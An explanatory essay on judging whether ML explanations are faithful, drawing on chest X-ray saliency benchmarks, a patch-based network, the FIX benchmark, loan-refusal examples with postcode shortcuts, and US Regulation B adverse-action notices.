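Most real data don't come with equations, so researchers ask experts to mark the relevant parts. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven heatmap methods on ten kinds of finding, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. A separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays, which showed how closely experts agree.

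Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap with the reference outlines was still 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its highest-scoring point fell inside them 29.4% less often. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether the heatmaps or the models were at fault.

A radiologist's outline of a collapsed lung records a fact that other radiologists can check. Using the outline to score a heatmap adds an expectation that the model should have used the same area. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears only in front of trees. An outline of the bird can't be treated as the correct explanation, because the model may have identified the species from the trees.

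*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that makes this problem easier to see. The network cuts each X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square without seeing the others, and averages the scores, so anyone can see how much each square contributed. It classified X-rays about as well as an ordinary network of the same design (AUROC 0.907 versus 0.908).

| Who or what chose the point | Average share of points inside the reference outline |
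| --- | --- |
| Radiologist | 81.4% |
| Scores of the network's own squares | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM, applied to the ordinary network | 37.6% |

Even a map built from the network's own calculation missed the outline more than half the time, so a miss is weak evidence that a heatmap is unfaithful. Some misses occur because radiologists and heatmaps mark the same thing differently. For example, radiologists outline the whole enlarged heart, while heatmaps typically highlight the edges that help the model most. Other misses reveal a fault in the model. In one false diagnosis of a collapsed lung, the map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. Three other heatmap methods, applied to the ordinary network, also highlighted the tube.

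Wienholt and colleagues also describe an imaginary network that detects fractures only by reading a letter on the X-ray, because every image with a fracture is marked "R" and every other image "L". An explanation method that correctly highlighted the letter would get a worse score than one that highlighted random bones, because the random highlights would sometimes land on a fracture and the correct ones never would.

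Scoring answers against expert outlines can favour even less informative ones. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of grouping pixels, words or measurements into features that experts would recognise. On images from gallbladder surgery, it scored each group of pixels by its overlap with the best-matching organ that surgeons had outlined. Putting the whole image into one group scored 0.46, while the best of the eight other methods scored 0.36. The score averages over all pixels and gives 0 to any pixel not in a group, which favours methods that leave nothing out.

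### When an explanation conflicts with the facts

Suppose an explanation attributes a refused loan to the applicant's postcode, but lenders know of no reason why postcodes should matter once they have taken income and debts into account. The explanation may be wrong, or the model may have learned a shortcut, for instance because a branch in that district wrongly recorded late payments as defaults. The model may also have discovered a real risk that lenders didn't know about, such as frequent floods that leave borrowers short of money after they repair their homes.

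| Meaning of the mismatch | Does changing the postcode change the model's decisions? | Does the postcode help predict repayment in independent records? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad explanation | No | Irrelevant |
| Shortcut | Yes | No |
| Discovery | Yes | Yes |

The bank should first test the model by rerunning many applications with other real postcodes. It should also change related details such as the branch, in case the model can infer the district from them. If none of these changes affects the decisions, the explanation is wrong, and the bank doesn't need to investigate lending.

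If the postcode does affect decisions, the bank can compare repayment across districts among borrowers with similar incomes and debts. It should use another lender's records if possible, since they would not contain the faulty branch's mistakes. The bank also can't tell from its own records whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it has refused a whole district for years, it may have to find out by approving some applicants it would normally reject.

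A pattern that survives this comparison still needs to be explained with evidence from outside the model, such as insurance claims for flood damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating a mechanism found inside a model as a hypothesis to test, not as a substitute for evidence from the field. Even a real pattern may be unfair or unlawful to use, for example if the postcode stands in for race, and repayment records can't settle whether it is.

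Some mismatches fit none of these descriptions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) discusses suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but help a model correct another measurement. Suppose people who apply for loans in December report incomes that include a yearly bonus. The month is unrelated to repayment, but a good model could use it to subtract the bonus. A loan officer would probably dismiss an explanation that cites December as absurd, and the month alone would not predict repayment in any lender's records. The bank could detect the month's role by retraining the model without it and checking whether predictions for new applicants get worse.

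### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to show how a setting can help people choose between tests of faithfulness. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which governs the notices, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rules don't prescribe a single method for selecting the reasons.

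The notices are meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate, by requiring them to state their reasons, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their next application. Giving "low income" as the reason would serve neither purpose if the model had used the postcode, even if income predicts repayment well. Under this law, it therefore still matters whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

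Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed for writing the notices. It works in four steps:

1. The lender groups related features into factors that it can name in a notice, such as credit history.
2. It chooses a reference profile of an applicant whom the model would approve.
3. It switches the factors from the reference values to the refused applicant's values, one at a time, and records how much each switch raises the predicted risk. It averages the results over every possible order.
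4. It reports the factors with the largest averages.

A reference profile close to the pass mark suits this setting, because a notice explains why the model refused someone instead of approving them. One of the example methods in the official interpretation also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Suppose a refused applicant earns $50,000, as do most people who narrowly pass, while a very strong applicant earns $90,000. Comparing the two could make income look like the reason for the refusal, although the refused applicant already earns enough. The procedure of Nair and colleagues allows a reference at the pass mark, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

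The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit enquiries independently add 2.5. Switching on a short history adds nothing if it happens before heavy credit use is switched on and 4 if it happens after, so its average across the two orders is 2.

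| Factor | Average used to select reasons | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice limited to two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. But if the figure for credit use is wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than fixing either named factor, and nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

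Ranking factors by the last column would create a different problem. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, the ranking would give no weight to either, as with the applicant whose postcode and debts were each grounds for refusal. Dividing the effect between them avoids this and also avoids counting a joint effect twice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender would have to justify its choice of method, because the rules don't specify one. Their argument concerns one proposed procedure, and they did not test whether real notices are accurate or help anyone.

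### A profession's prior beliefs

Domain context has an advantage over a loan officer's opinion because other people can inspect and dispute it. Anyone can repeat a calculation with the Lorenz equations or ask another radiologist to examine an X-ray. An applicant can read Regulation B and argue that a lender has misapplied it. People can't check a loan officer's hunch this way, and her replacement may have a different one. Domain facts are also the right standard for judging any claim about the world in an explanation, such as that people with low incomes repay less often.

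But a profession's knowledge is incomplete, and rewarding explanations for matching it can repeat the problem of prior beliefs on a larger scale. Suppose an explanation of a sepsis prediction makes four accurate claims. Three fully match the experts' criteria, and the fourth describes a warning sign that doctors haven't yet discovered. The explanation scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 under the method of Havaldar and colleagues. Deleting the fourth claim raises the score to 1, so a developer who selected models or prompts by this score would be selecting against discoveries.

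Some definitions have the same effect. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines explainability as the ability to connect an interpretation of a model with existing knowledge in the field. Under that definition, people could understand exactly how a model works and still not count it as explainable, because what it learned doesn't yet connect with known physics. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans would have been in a similar position if they had accepted only ideas already in their textbooks.

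Experts may also disagree about what belongs on the list, as Jin, Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge about their own benchmark. Even a correct list may leave out how its items work together. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of cell-type predictions with established marker genes, which biologists use to identify cells. Genes that closely related cell types share provided little evidence by themselves and became informative mainly in combination with other genes. A score that only counts marker genes would miss these combinations. The paper's conclusions also depended strongly on the choice of biological reference.

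The objection is much weaker against the credit rules, because they require lenders to state the factors they actually used, whether or not other lenders would recognise them. If a model refused an applicant mainly because of flooding in his district, which it inferred from his postcode, the bank could not satisfy the rules by writing "low income", even if every loan officer found that reason more convincing.
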